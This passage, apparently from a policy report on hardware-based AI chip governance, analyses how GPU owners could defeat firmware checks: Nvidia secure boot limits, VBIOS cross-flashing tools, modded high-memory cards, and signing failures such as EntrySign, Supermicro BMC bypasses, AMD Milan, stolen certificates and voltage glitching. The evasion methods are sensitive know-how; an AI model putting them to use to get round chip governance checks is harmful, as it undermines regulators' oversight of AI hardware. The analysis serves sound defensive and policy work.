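According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, secure boot allows only firmware that Nvidia has signed to run during startup, and hardware prevents anyone from changing the firmware after it loads, until the next reset. They write that these mechanisms together ensure that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware".

A valid signature is strong evidence of where the code came from, but a regulator usually needs to know what the code does. If Nvidia adds a location check to GSP-RM in its March driver release, GSP-FMC will still accept the February release, which lacks the check, because Nvidia signed that one too.

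To reject the February release, the chip needs a separate rule setting the oldest version it will accept. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that HGX Hopper systems, which combine several GPUs on one board, do not support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware blocks the older version or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs it.

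The March release could also contain a flaw that the owner could trigger by sending it a command. Protecting the code from changes in memory does not rule this out, because an attacker can sometimes make unmodified code do something its author never intended. Secure boot also cannot make up for a badly designed signature check in one of the earlier programs.

Secure boot in the GPU also leaves the host driver unverified. The FSP checks the firmware in the message but cannot verify which program sent it. Nova-core, for example, is not Nvidia's standard driver, but it can send the FSP a valid Chain of Trust message because it uses Nvidia's signed firmware. A kernel driver from which the owner has removed a governance check can do the same.

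Secure boot does not send anyone a record of the firmware it accepted, so an outsider who wants to know which version is running needs other evidence from the GPU.

### Which attacks Nvidia designed for

Nvidia's published threat model covers confidential computing mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur list these attacks as in scope:

- software attacks;
- basic physical attacks;
- software rollback;
- attacks on the cryptography;
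- rollback and replay of data.

The white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its scope. This makes it narrower and more useful than Nvidia's earlier post about the H100, which simply listed "physical attacks" among the threats it addressed.

Software rollback matters most for governance, but the white paper gives little detail on how Nvidia prevents it. Its mitigations section explains how the GPU rejects old messages that an attacker has recorded and resent, which is a different problem from running old firmware. It also recommends attestation to confirm that the GPU has the correct firmware. A cloud customer who finds old firmware can refuse to upload his data. In a governance case, the GPU's owner already has his data and wants the old firmware, so detecting it through attestation does not stop him unless the chip or a regulator acts on the result.

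The boundary between basic and sophisticated physical attacks is also less favourable than it looks. The white paper's example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device that someone inserts into a connection to record the traffic, and encryption defeats it. Gu and colleagues' example of a sophisticated attack is opening the chip's package and probing the connections inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the GPU.

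That is reasonable protection for a cloud customer, because a hosting company would have to risk an expensive GPU to steal one customer's data. But an owner with thousands of GPUs can spare a few. If opening them reveals a flaw that he can exploit through software, he can exploit it on the rest without opening them.

Nertney and Mandakolathur also note that the GPU disables JTAG, a hardware interface for debugging chips, in confidential computing mode. They do not describe what JTAG can reach on a production GPU in ordinary mode. Secure boot also runs outside confidential computing mode, but a regulator cannot assume that all the white paper's other protections are active on a GPU whose owner has left the mode off.

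## Changing the firmware stored on the graphics board (VBIOS)

Part of the GPU's startup firmware is stored in a separate flash memory chip on the circuit board. The owner can rewrite it from the server with nvflash, Nvidia's flashing program, or bypass Nvidia's software by attaching an external programmer to the flash chip. The GPU's startup checks determine whether it will use the rewritten firmware.

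### What a VBIOS contains

A VBIOS consists of several images stored one after another. Linux kernel documentation lists four for one Ampere chip. The first is a standard BIOS image, and the second contains a driver that puts a picture on the screen before the operating system loads. The other two hold secure firmware, including FWSEC, which sets up protected memory on Ampere, and the code that initialises the hardware. FWSEC's signatures are stored directly beside its code.

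The VBIOS also holds settings. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 24 GB BIOS* lists those for Nvidia's own "Founders Edition" RTX 4090, a consumer card from the Ada generation. The card has a power target of 450 watts, a maximum of 600 watts, and a rated temperature limit of 83°C. Its clock runs at 2,235 MHz and boosts to 2,520 MHz, and it supports one type of memory from one manufacturer. The image also contains ID numbers for the chip and board models.

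Some limits are set in the chip itself, so changing the VBIOS does not remove them. When a TechPowerUp forum user asked whether an RTX 3090 VBIOS image would enable the disabled cores in an RTX 3080 Ti, others replied that it would not, because Nvidia sets core counts with fuses inside the chip. ATI, the graphics company that AMD later bought, used to rely on the BIOS to disable parts of its chips. Around 2003, hobbyists could turn a Radeon 9500 into the more expensive 9700 by changing its firmware, and ATI eventually stopped relying on the BIOS for this.

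The restrictions on export versions such as the H800 could likewise be stored in fuses or in the VBIOS. If they were in fuses, cross-flashing (installing a different board's image) could not remove them. If they were in the VBIOS, Nvidia would have to make the chip refuse the H100's image to prevent their removal.

### Edited images and cross-flashing

An owner who wants to raise a card's power limit could edit the number in the VBIOS, but that invalidates Nvidia's signature if the signature covers that part of the file. The owner could instead install on the card an unmodified image from a similar card with a higher limit, and its signature would still be valid. Preventing this requires a check that the image matches the hardware.

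Nvidia introduced signature enforcement gradually. In September 2014, Andy Ritger of Nvidia told the developers of the Nouveau driver that some functions of Maxwell-generation chips would be available only to firmware that Nvidia had signed (Ritger 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). The list of restricted functions was short, but he expected it to grow.

People disagree about when owners lost the ability to edit VBIOS. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) dates the signature checks to Maxwell, but one commenter remembers making his own image for a Titan X and calls Maxwell the last generation that allowed it. Both could be right if Maxwell verified the programs in the VBIOS but not the settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* describes the checks as a measure against counterfeiters,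 who could otherwise sell a cheap card that identified itself as an expensive one.

### What the 2023 tools got past

In August 2023 two members of the TechPowerUp forum released modified versions of nvflash, Kefi's NVflashk and Veii's OMGVflash. According to TechPowerUp's article, edited images worked on generations up to Turing, while Ada cards accepted only cross-flashing. Its headline said more broadly that the signature lock was broken, and some press coverage also failed to distinguish between the generations. Peddie, in *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards*, wrote that the tools bypassed both signature and vendor checks on cards up to the RTX 4090.

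The developers claimed much less. nvflash writes an image only if the identity numbers in the file match those of the card. In TechPowerUp's *nvflashk* thread (2023), Kefi explained that he had found nvflash's built-in override for this check and forced it on. He warned that a GPU might not start with an image written by his tool, and he did not believe the tool would install modified images.

Veii's tool skips more of the comparisons, including one that blocks older versions. But in *(omg)vflash* (2023), a thread that now shows his name as "Deleted member 218758", he wrote that it bypasses only the tests that run before the flashing command reaches the GPU. The GPU's Falcon processor can still reject the image.

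TechPowerUp inspected both programs and found only a few changes to the original nvflash, Nvidia's update program. This is good evidence that the developers had bypassed only checks in nvflash, because it runs on the owner's computer and editing it cannot alter a check inside the GPU. A governance check that relied on nvflash to reject the wrong firmware would be just as easy to remove.

The claim about edited images on Pascal and Turing is less well supported. Veii claimed full access on Pascal and partial access on Turing, where he could not verify the result because Nvidia had added further layers of authentication. He had experimented with bad checksums on Pascal, but a checksum only catches accidental errors, and anyone can recalculate it after an edit. He was unsure what would happen with a wrong signature when asked. Another member recalled a modder who had run a customised image with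 higher clock speeds on a Pascal laptop GPU. If that is true, the GPU probably never verified those settings.

| Generation | Edited image | Signed image from another board |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | One owner says he ran his own on a Titan X | Works, according to Veii |
| Pascal | Veii claims it works, but was unsure about a wrong signature | Works, according to Veii, but one attempt on a GP100 failed |
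| Turing | Veii claims partial access, which he could not verify | Works, according to Veii |
| Ampere | Neither developer claims it works | An MSI RTX 3080 ran an ASUS image |
| Ada | Neither developer claims it works | An ASUS RTX 4090 ran Nvidia's Founders Edition image |

The GP100 is the closest of these to a modern data-centre GPU, since Nvidia used that chip in its Pascal data-centre cards. A user on TechPowerUp's forum tried to install the image of the Quadro GP100, a workstation card, on a different GP100 board. OMGVflash overrode the board comparison, but the write failed and left the firmware unchanged. The GPU may have refused an image for another product, or the flash chip may have been hard to write to, and one report isn't enough to tell which.

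Cross-flashing can also spoil the data that a monitoring agent collects. After the owner of an RTX 3080 installed another board's image, one of his monitoring programs stopped showing the card's power draw. Kefi replied that losing accurate power readings is common after cross-flashing. An auditor who used power draw to estimate a GPU's workload could therefore get wrong numbers from an unmodified agent and driver.

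### Consumer cards with extra memory

The RTX 4090 comes with 24 GB of memory, but workshops in China sell a version with 48 GB because large AI models need the space. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* put the price of a modified RTX 4090D at about $2,500, compared with $7,000 for Nvidia's 48 GB workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada. Cloud companies were renting out the modified cards. Such tampering would matter for governance because a business can repeat it on many cards, and the cards still work well enough for paying customers.

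Converting an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of memory requires new hardware as well as new firmware. Tom's Hardware described how VIK-on, a Russian technician, moved the GPU and its 12 memory chips from an ordinary card to a $142 replacement board with room for memory on both sides. He then added 12 more chips and installed what the article calls "leaked, modified firmware". PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is (slightly) easier* describes the same firmware as a leaked Nvidia BIOS that can support different amounts of memory.

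It is unclear where the firmware came from. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* cites a YouTuber who attributes it to internal Nvidia tools stolen by hackers. He claims that these tools can change a card's memory settings without invalidating any checksum or signature. The group LAPSUS$ did steal about a terabyte of Nvidia's data in 2022, including source code for drivers and firmware, as AleksandarK reported at the time in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware*. But the YouTuber's claim is the only evidence linking that theft to the 48 GB cards.

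The simplest explanation, cross-flashing from the RTX 6000 Ada, which already has 48 GB, doesn't fit the modified cards very well. UNIKO's Hardware (2025) lists their power target as 450 watts, the same as an ordinary RTX 4090's, while the RTX 6000 Ada's is about 300. The two also use different types of memory. The modified card works with Nvidia's ordinary GeForce driver, which suggests that it still identifies itself as an RTX 4090.

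Two explanations seem more likely. Nvidia may have signed an image for internal testing that accepts several memory layouts, and somebody leaked it. Or the modders may have edited a retail image in a part the signature does not cover. Memory settings have evidently been open to change for years. Tom's Hardware reports that hobbyists learned to disable memory channels as far back as the Turing generation, and that repairers used this to rescue cards with faulty memory, such as an RTX 3090 left with 20 GB instead of 24.

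None of these reports includes an analysis of the image's signature, so they don't show which explanation is right. They also don't claim that the modders have Nvidia's signing key, which would let them do far more than add memory. If a signed test image leaked, Nvidia has to make the chips reject that image, but if the modders edited an unsigned area, Nvidia has to extend the signature to cover it.

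### Evidence from the Blackwell generation

Similar claims about Blackwell consumer cards have appeared since late 2025, but the evidence for them is weaker. In December 2025, a Chinese repair technician said that RTX 5080s with 32 GB of memory, twice the usual amount, were already common. Maruccia (2025), in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, thought the modders were "likely" using material from the 2022 theft, but treated the whole claim as unconfirmed.

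In 2026 a Shenzhen manufacturer advertised an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory, three times the usual amount, for $3,888. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* found the specifications contradictory because the advertised type of memory cannot reach 96 GB on such a board. The article also repeats a rumour that leaked RTX 5090 firmware had been circulating for months.

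A second 96 GB card appeared in November on Goofish, a Chinese marketplace. According to *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 получила 96 ГБ памяти*, from the Russian site iXBT, the seller also offered the board's plans and a modified VBIOS, but only to companies that would sign a confidentiality agreement. His photograph shows only one side of the board, which has 48 GB on it. VIK-on expected the VBIOS to be the main obstacle to a working card. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reported that he also thought this card was based on the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, a workstation card that comes with 96 GB. If the seller had reused that card's firmware too, this would be cross-flashing between products, which would not have required him to defeat a signature.

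Board firmware images also leak. Tom's Hardware's *Unverified BIOS allegedly pushes RTX 5090D to over 2000 Watts* describes one for an ASUS card with a power limit of 2,001 watts, compared with 575 watts for the standard RTX 5090. Nobody had verified that image either. There are many unconfirmed reports about Blackwell, but no independent test of a modified card.

All of these are consumer cards, with memory chips that a skilled technician can solder. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so this conversion would not work on it. The firmware problem could still affect data-centre GPUs, because they also depend on signed images that Nvidia has to keep from leaking.

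### Binding firmware to a device

Nvidia signs images for many products. To keep an image off the wrong board, the GPU has to compare part of the signed image with something the owner can't change, such as a number in its fuses. This comparison can be loose or strict.

Ampere and Ada cards seem to tie a VBIOS image to the chip model. Tom's Hardware reports that the firmware compares its device number with one inside the chip, and Kefi found that an RTX 4090 would not accept an image for an RTX 3060. The cards do not tie the image to the board, since an ASUS card ran Nvidia's Founders Edition image.

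Binding a firmware image to a chip model would not be enough for some governance checks. If Nvidia sold the same GPU at home and abroad but put a location check only in the export image, an owner abroad could install the domestic image, which would be validly signed and match the chip model. Nvidia could prevent this by setting a fuse in every exported GPU and having the startup firmware reject the domestic image if the fuse is set. Nvidia could still use one signed image for all exported GPUs.

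A licensing design needs a stricter match, which ties each permission to a single GPU. Suppose an owner has a thousand GPUs but a licence for only one, GPU 1001, whose flash chip stores a signed permission to run until 31 March. If the permission contains only the date, the owner can copy it to the other 999. If Nvidia signs the date together with the number 1001, GPU 1002 can compare that number with the one in its own fuses and reject the copy. The owner can't change 1001 to 1002 without invalidating the signature.

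Nvidia has not disclosed how far it does any of this on its data-centre GPUs. Its compatibility matrix for confidential computing lists the VBIOS version, the product model and the VBIOS's reference manifest, which is Nvidia's signed list of expected measurements. An outside verifier might therefore be able to detect cross-flashing, where a GPU runs another product's image, but this would not stop the GPU from starting. Nvidia's public documentation does not specify whether a Hopper or Blackwell chip refuses an image signed for a different board. A laboratory could test this with two different H100 products, and anyone planning to rely on a check in the VBIOS should have that test done first.

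### What rewriting the flash chip achieves

If the GPU verifies the whole firmware image and ties it to the device, the owner gains very little by rewriting the flash chip, because the GPU won't start with an edited image.

The owner has more success changing anything the signature doesn't cover. He can set unsigned settings to any value, so a governance check has to treat them as his own input.

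The owner can restore an old stored record even if it carries a valid signature. For example, if a licence allows 30 days of use and the GPU stores the number of remaining days in its flash chip, the owner can copy the chip's contents on the first day and write them back on the thirtieth. The GPU then has 30 days again. Binding the record to the device doesn't prevent this, because the record returns to the same device. The GPU needs a counter that the owner can't turn back, or a fresh confirmation from outside the GPU.

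An attacker could also replace the flash chip with a device that imitates it, supplying Nvidia's image when the GPU checks the firmware and a different one when the GPU reads it again. This fails if the GPU copies the image before checking it, as Hopper does with the firmware it takes from the server.

Installing another board's VBIOS image on an H100 might change the model name that the server displays, but the H100 would still sign its attestation reports with the identity key in its fuses.

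## How firmware signing has failed

An owner who cannot get an edited firmware image past the GPU's signature checks can look for a flaw in the signing system. Researchers and criminals have found such flaws in the cryptography, the code that applies it, the protection of private keys and the hardware that runs the check. The best-documented cases come from AMD processors and Supermicro server boards, but those products rely on the same kinds of signatures as Nvidia's GPUs.

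### Weak cryptography: EntrySign

In 2024 Google researchers found that they could make AMD processors accept forged microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD issues signed patches for this code. Rizzo, Janke and colleagues named the flaw EntrySign and wrote in a conference talk summary that it let them run any microcode they liked and change what the processor's instructions do.

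The weakness was in the fingerprint that AMD signed, so the researchers did not have to break RSA, the signature method. AMD's processors computed this fingerprint with CMAC, a message-authentication code, instead of a hash function. Such a code lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes made by outsiders, but it does not protect against someone who knows the key.

CMAC works through a message one block at a time and carries a running value from each block to the next. A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the problem. The running value starts at 0. For each number in the message, the toy version adds that number to the running value, multiplies by 7, adds 3 and keeps the last two digits. The 7 and the 3 are the key. The message "5, 2" gives 38 and then 83, and the last value, 83, is its fingerprint.

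Suppose an attacker wants a message that starts with 9. He knows the key, so he can calculate that the running value after the 9 is 66. In the genuine message, the last multiplication started from 40 (38 plus 2). He needs a second number that also gives 40, and 74 works because 66 plus 74 is 140, whose last two digits are 40. The message "9, 74" therefore also has the fingerprint 83, and a signature on the first message is also valid for the second. Without the key, he could not have calculated the 66 or the 40. A proper hash function has no key, and knowing every intermediate value does not help an attacker control the result.

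Every AMD processor that verifies a patch has to contain the CMAC key, so extracting it from one chip is enough to attack all the chips that share it. In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, Solar Designer (2025) quotes Google as saying that an old processor from Zen 1, the first of AMD's Zen generations, contained an example key from a document published by NIST, the American standards agency. Google says AMD reused this key until at least Zen 4.

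AMD also used CMAC to check the RSA public key that comes with each patch. The researchers could create a different public key with the same fingerprint as AMD's, and the processor would accept it. Storing only a fingerprint of the public key in the chip, as Nvidia does on Jetson Thor, is therefore safe only if the fingerprint is made with a strong hash function.

HMAC, another kind of message-authentication code, stays as strong as its underlying hash function even when the key is public. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Campbell, 2025), a reply in the same email thread, quotes Solar Designer's guess that AMD had wrongly expected the same of CMAC.

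Google reported EntrySign to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD sent a fix to its customers in December, and both companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. They first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, but TechSpot reported that AMD later added Zen 5. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-36347* also lists the Instinct MI300A, an AMD accelerator that has CPU cores and a GPU in one package. The flaw would be in the CPU cores. A regulator should confirm the listing with AMD.

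AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the processor's security firmware so the new check is in place before anyone can load a forged patch. The fix ships in the BIOS, the startup firmware on the server's main board, and each manufacturer has to prepare its own version. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists fixed versions for more than 30 boards and board families. When the Zen 5 fix came out, only MSI had it ready, and only for some boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*.

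An operating-system update cannot replace the BIOS update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a machine with the old BIOS cannot load AMD's newest microcode because the old BIOS does not support the new signatures. The last AMD release such a machine can load is from October 2025. An owner who refuses the BIOS update therefore misses later microcode updates, but the server keeps working and keeps accepting forged patches.

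On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the FSP verifies GSP-FMC using SHA-384, a proper hash function, so EntrySign has no direct counterpart at that step. Public descriptions of the GPUs' startup do not specify the hash function used at the other steps.

### Faulty verification logic: Supermicro

Strong cryptography does not help if the program using it verifies the wrong data. Supermicro signs the firmware for its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. In January 2025 the company patched three flaws that Nvidia's Offensive Security Research Team had found in the BMC's update process.

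The most instructive of the three failures was a design mistake. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), written for the security company Binarly, describes how the BMC verifies an update. The new firmware image contains a table listing where each of its parts is and whether the signature covers it. The BMC hashes the signed parts as if they were one continuous file and verifies an RSA signature on the result. It relied on the new image's own table, so whoever supplied the image also decided which parts the BMC would verify.

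Suppose an attacker wants to replace the kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system. He moves the genuine kernel to an empty part of the image, puts his own in its place, and changes the table to point to the moved copy. The BMC hashes the genuine kernel, verifies the signature, and installs the whole image. At the next restart, it runs the attacker's kernel because it is in the usual place.

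Supermicro's first fix required the parts listed in the table to be at approved positions and allowed only certain parts to count as signed. But the BMC still searched the image for a table and used the first one it found, without making sure it was the right one. Binarly's researchers put their own table ahead of the genuine one and described all the signed content as a single part with an approved name and position. This satisfied the new rules and left the bootloader's usual place free for their own code.

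The second fix required the table to be at a fixed position, but on one board Supermicro removed the earlier restrictions at the same time. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that Binarly bypassed this fix too. Supermicro took more than a year to deal with the cause, in its third round of patches in January 2026. On that board, the table that the BMC reads must now be the one that the signature covers.

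Some weaknesses remain. Ivanov found that Supermicro had kept the same signing keys. On another board, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full administrator rights could bypass them. Supermicro advertises a hardware root of trust on that board, but in 2025 the root of trust verified only the bootloader at startup, so Binarly's altered kernel still ran. Regulators should ask which programs a product's root of trust verifies.

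Official severity ratings can understate the risk to on-chip governance checks. The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, both medium, for the two flaws that Binarly disclosed in September 2025. Exploit Intel lists 6.4 for EntrySign. Scores are lower when an attack requires administrator rights, because an outside hacker has to obtain them first. A server's owner already has those rights, so a medium-rated flaw may be all they need. For one of the Supermicro flaws, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) records no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total".

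### A mistake in permanent code: AMD's Milan

AMD also verified the wrong data in Milan, its Zen 3 server processor, but there the mistake is in code that nobody can change. Milan's separate security processor starts from a permanent boot ROM, much as the FSP does in an H100. AMD encrypted some of this processor's firmware and signed the encrypted file, so the signature does not cover the decrypted version that the chip runs.

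*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that changes the decryption key, so that a file with a valid signature decrypts into something AMD never wrote. AMD had protected the key with an HMAC, but every Milan processor uses the same HMAC secret. Extracting that secret from one chip therefore defeats the protection on all of them, as with CMAC in EntrySign.

Decrypting a file with the wrong key normally produces useless random bytes. Shen and Qin searched for a key that would turn the first four bytes into one instruction of their choice. That takes around 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) attempts, which a computer can make in minutes. Choosing the next instruction as well would take around 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which is impractical. One instruction was enough, because it could make the processor jump to other code that the boot ROM had copied into memory,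 rejected and failed to erase.

AMD's older Zen 1 design does not have this flaw because its signature covers the decrypted firmware. Zen 4 and Zen 5 avoid it with an extra hash of the decrypted firmware. The flawed chip is newer than Zen 1, so a regulator cannot assume that each generation keeps the strengths of the one before.

AMD mentioned the flaw in a 2021 security bulletin but gave no technical details. It stopped issuing encrypted firmware and gave later releases a higher security version so that remote customers could distinguish them from the vulnerable ones. But Milan chips still accept the old signed release, so a chip's owner can reinstall it and run their own code on the security processor. AMD advises users who don't rely on confidential computing to rewrite the flash chip with an official image. This helps a buyer who suspects tampering during delivery, but not a regulator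 who suspects the owner.

Once Shen and Qin were running their own code, they found that it could write to the chip's security fuses. One set of fuses can hold the hash of a custom public key, and the boot ROM gives that key priority over AMD's. An attacker who programs those fuses becomes the chip's permanent firmware signer. The same lack of write protection let the researchers extract the secret behind the processor's attestation keys. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attacker first has to exploit the older flaw.

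Anyone who asks Nvidia where it stores the hash of its firmware-signing key should therefore also ask which software can write to that location.

### Stolen keys: the Nvidia certificates

An attacker who has the manufacturer's private key can sign any code. The data that LAPSUS$ stole from Nvidia and published in 2022 included two code-signing certificates for Windows software. Each certificate is a statement by VeriSign, a company that Windows trusts, that a particular key belongs to Nvidia. One was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*. Criminals still used them after they had expired. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reports that within days, at least two programs that had Nvidia's signature but didn't come from Nvidia had appeared in VirusTotal, a malware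 database.

Windows accepted the expired certificates because it has to support old drivers, and a lot of working hardware would stop if every driver failed when its certificate expired. A timestamp can solve this by showing that the company signed the driver while the certificate was still valid. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* says that Windows requires a timestamp for certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Microsoft exempted certificates issued before that date, including the Nvidia certificate that expired in 2014.

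In a later version of Windows 10, Microsoft began requiring new drivers on machines with Secure Boot on to have certificates whose issuers had checked the applicant's identity more thoroughly. Neither of the Nvidia certificates was of that type, but an exception for older certificates still covered them. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* adds that Windows' driver check does not enforce expiry or revocation. Administrators could write their own rules to reject the stolen certificates, as ITPro recommended. Under on-chip governance, however, the administrator works for the owner, who can leave such a rule out.

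The leak did not let anyone sign GPU firmware. The leaked certificates are for Windows programs, and the GPU's boot ROM does not rely on Windows to determine which signatures to trust. None of these reports mentions a stolen firmware key.

If someone stole a firmware key, or an insider misused one, the problem would be much harder to fix. An expiry date would not help, because the owner could set back any clock the GPU has. Nvidia would have to make each chip reject the stolen key, perhaps by setting a revocation fuse like those in Jetson Thor. Setting the fuse would require a firmware update, which an owner who wanted to use the stolen key would not install. Revoking a key also makes the chip reject all the genuine firmware signed with it, so Nvidia would first have to sign replacements with another key.

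### Hardware faults: voltage glitching

A correct signature check can still give the wrong answer if somebody disturbs the chip while the check runs. Voltage glitching, for example, briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage so that the chip makes an error without crashing.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used this method on the security processor in three generations of AMD server chips, Zen 1 to Zen 3. At startup, the boot ROM loads AMD's public key from the flash chip and compares its hash with a stored value. The researchers replaced AMD's key with their own and dropped the voltage during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the processor accepted their key and ran firmware they had signed.

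The attack used a microcontroller (about $30) to control the timing and a programmer (about $12) to rewrite the flash chip. The researchers also had to solder two wires to the server board and find the right timing for each processor. They prepared a Zen 3 machine in less than four hours.

| Processor | Successes with tuned settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 of 18,309 attempts | 0.197% |
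| Zen 2 | 6 of 3,467 attempts | 0.173% |
| Zen 3 | 6 of 4,653 attempts | 0.129% |

These low rates are enough for an attacker because failed attempts can be repeated quickly. The microcontroller resets the machine and tries again roughly 1,100 times an hour. Buhren and Krachenfels reported that a successful attempt took an average of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

The altered firmware stays in the flash chip, but the boot ROM would reject it at the next start, so the microcontroller has to stay inside the server and repeat the glitch at every restart. An owner with thousands of machines would have to modify each one. At $30 apiece, the parts would cost very little compared with AI chips, so the main expense would be skilled labour.

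A glitch on one machine can also help an owner look for a software attack that works on many machines. Buhren and Krachenfels used a glitch to make a Zen 3 processor decrypt its own firmware, which they then studied.

AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. It cannot change the boot ROM in chips it has sold. Future chips could monitor their own voltage, and the researchers thought one Nvidia patent was promising. It describes circuits with separate power supplies that monitor each other for sudden voltage drops. The researchers warned that some glitches might still escape detection, and that an electromagnetic pulse can cause similar errors without interfering with the power supply. Nvidia's countermeasures, which date from its Turing generation, would need independent testing on an H100.

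### Flaws in correctly signed code

Sometimes the signature check works, but the genuine code it accepts has a bug. Two of the three Supermicro flaws that Nvidia's team found were of this kind. The BMC's signed code did not properly check the data in uploaded images, so a malicious image could overwrite nearby memory and make the BMC run the attacker's code.

Shen and Qin report that an audit by AMD and Google found multiple vulnerabilities in the firmware of AMD's security processor. After AMD published part of the source code in 2023, the researcher Dohrmann found more, including typing errors and missing checks on input.

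GSP-RM is exposed in the same way through the commands it accepts from the owner's driver, and its source code is closed, so outsiders cannot review it as Dohrmann reviewed AMD's. An owner who used such a flaw to switch off a governance check would have to repeat the attack after each restart, but could automate it.

The component that contains a flaw matters more to a regulator than the severity score Nvidia's security bulletins give it. In May 2026 Nvidia fixed 14 vulnerabilities in its GPU drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council places it in the Linux display driver and describes it as a "use-after-free" flaw, which means the driver keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker who puts their own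 data in that memory may be able to take control of the driver.

An attacker needs access to the server before he can exploit CVE-2026-24187. Because of this, a customer with GPU servers on an isolated network asked whether patching was mandatory in a post on Nvidia's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. The flaw is serious for a cloud company, because a customer with an ordinary account might use it to take over the machine. The server's owner gains almost nothing from it, since he can already replace the driver. A flaw in GSP-RM could be far more useful to him, even with a much lower severity score.

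### Which failures a vendor can repair

An owner who wants to evade a check on thousands of chips needs an attack that works on all of them, does not require opening each machine, and keeps working after the manufacturer tries to fix the flaw.

| Failure | Does it work on every chip of a model? | Must the attacker open each machine? | Can the vendor repair it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | Yes, on chips without the fix | No | Yes, with a BIOS update |
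| Supermicro's BMC checks | Yes, on boards with the flawed firmware | No | Yes, but it took three attempts |
| Milan's boot ROM | Yes | No | No; AMD could only make newer firmware distinguishable from old |
| Stolen Windows certificates | Not a chip flaw; works on any Windows machine that accepts them | No | Yes, by blocking the certificates |
| Voltage glitching | Yes, after tuning for each processor | Yes | No, because the boot ROM is permanent |
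| Flaw in signed firmware | Usually, if the chip runs the flawed version | No | Yes, with a new release |

Milan is the worst case because the attack needs only software, works on every Milan chip, and exploits a flaw that AMD cannot remove. A similar mistake in the boot ROM of the H100's FSP could defeat every check in the firmware that loads after it, on every H100 already sold.

The repairs in the last column also depend on the owner to install them, and an owner who is using a flaw to avoid a location check has no reason to patch it.

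None of these attacks broke the firmware signing of a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. That is only modest evidence in Nvidia's favour, because most of these flaws became public only when skilled researchers chose to examine a particular product and published their findings. AMD issued its bulletin on Milan more than four years before Shen and Qin showed publicly what the flaw allowed. A smuggler who found a similar flaw in the H100 would have good reason to keep it secret.

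## Rollback to older signed firmware and the fuses that block it

An owner who can't find a flaw in the newest firmware can try an older release, which still has a valid signature. To reject it, the chip needs a permanent record of the oldest version it should run.

### The version floor

A chip with rollback protection runs firmware only if its signature is valid and its version number is at least the chip's minimum. If the minimum is 4, the chip accepts versions 4 and 5 but rejects version 3, even though Nvidia's signature on version 3 is genuine. The signature must cover the version number as well as the code, or the owner could relabel version 3 as version 9.

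The chip stores the floor, f, in fuses, which are bits of memory that it can change from 0 to 1 ("burn") but never back. Some game consoles use them to stop players from reinstalling old system software. In a simple design, f is the number of burnt fuses. With eight fuses, 11100000 means that f is 3, and burning one more raises it to 4. Software can't lower f again because it can't reset a burnt fuse. Once all eight are burnt, f stays at 8, and the manufacturer can't block any more releases this way.

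Storing the minimum version as an ordinary binary number would take fewer fuses, but a burnt fuse can't be reset. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean turning two burnt fuses back to 0. A manufacturer could write each new minimum version into a fresh set of fuses, but it would eventually run out. Nvidia's public GPU documentation does not specify which encoding its chips use.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If Nvidia had 64 spare bits and burnt one for each monthly release, they would last a little over five years.

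A manufacturer can save fuses by giving firmware a security version, separate from the release number, and increasing it only when older releases must be blocked. AMD's Milan server processor, for example, has security versions from 0 to 255 for each of three layers of code: the bootloader, the firmware that protects virtual machines, and the microcode. A separate number also helps a company that maintains several driver series at once. Nvidia could repair the same flaw in its 550 and 575 series and give both repaired releases security version 4, despite their different release numbers.

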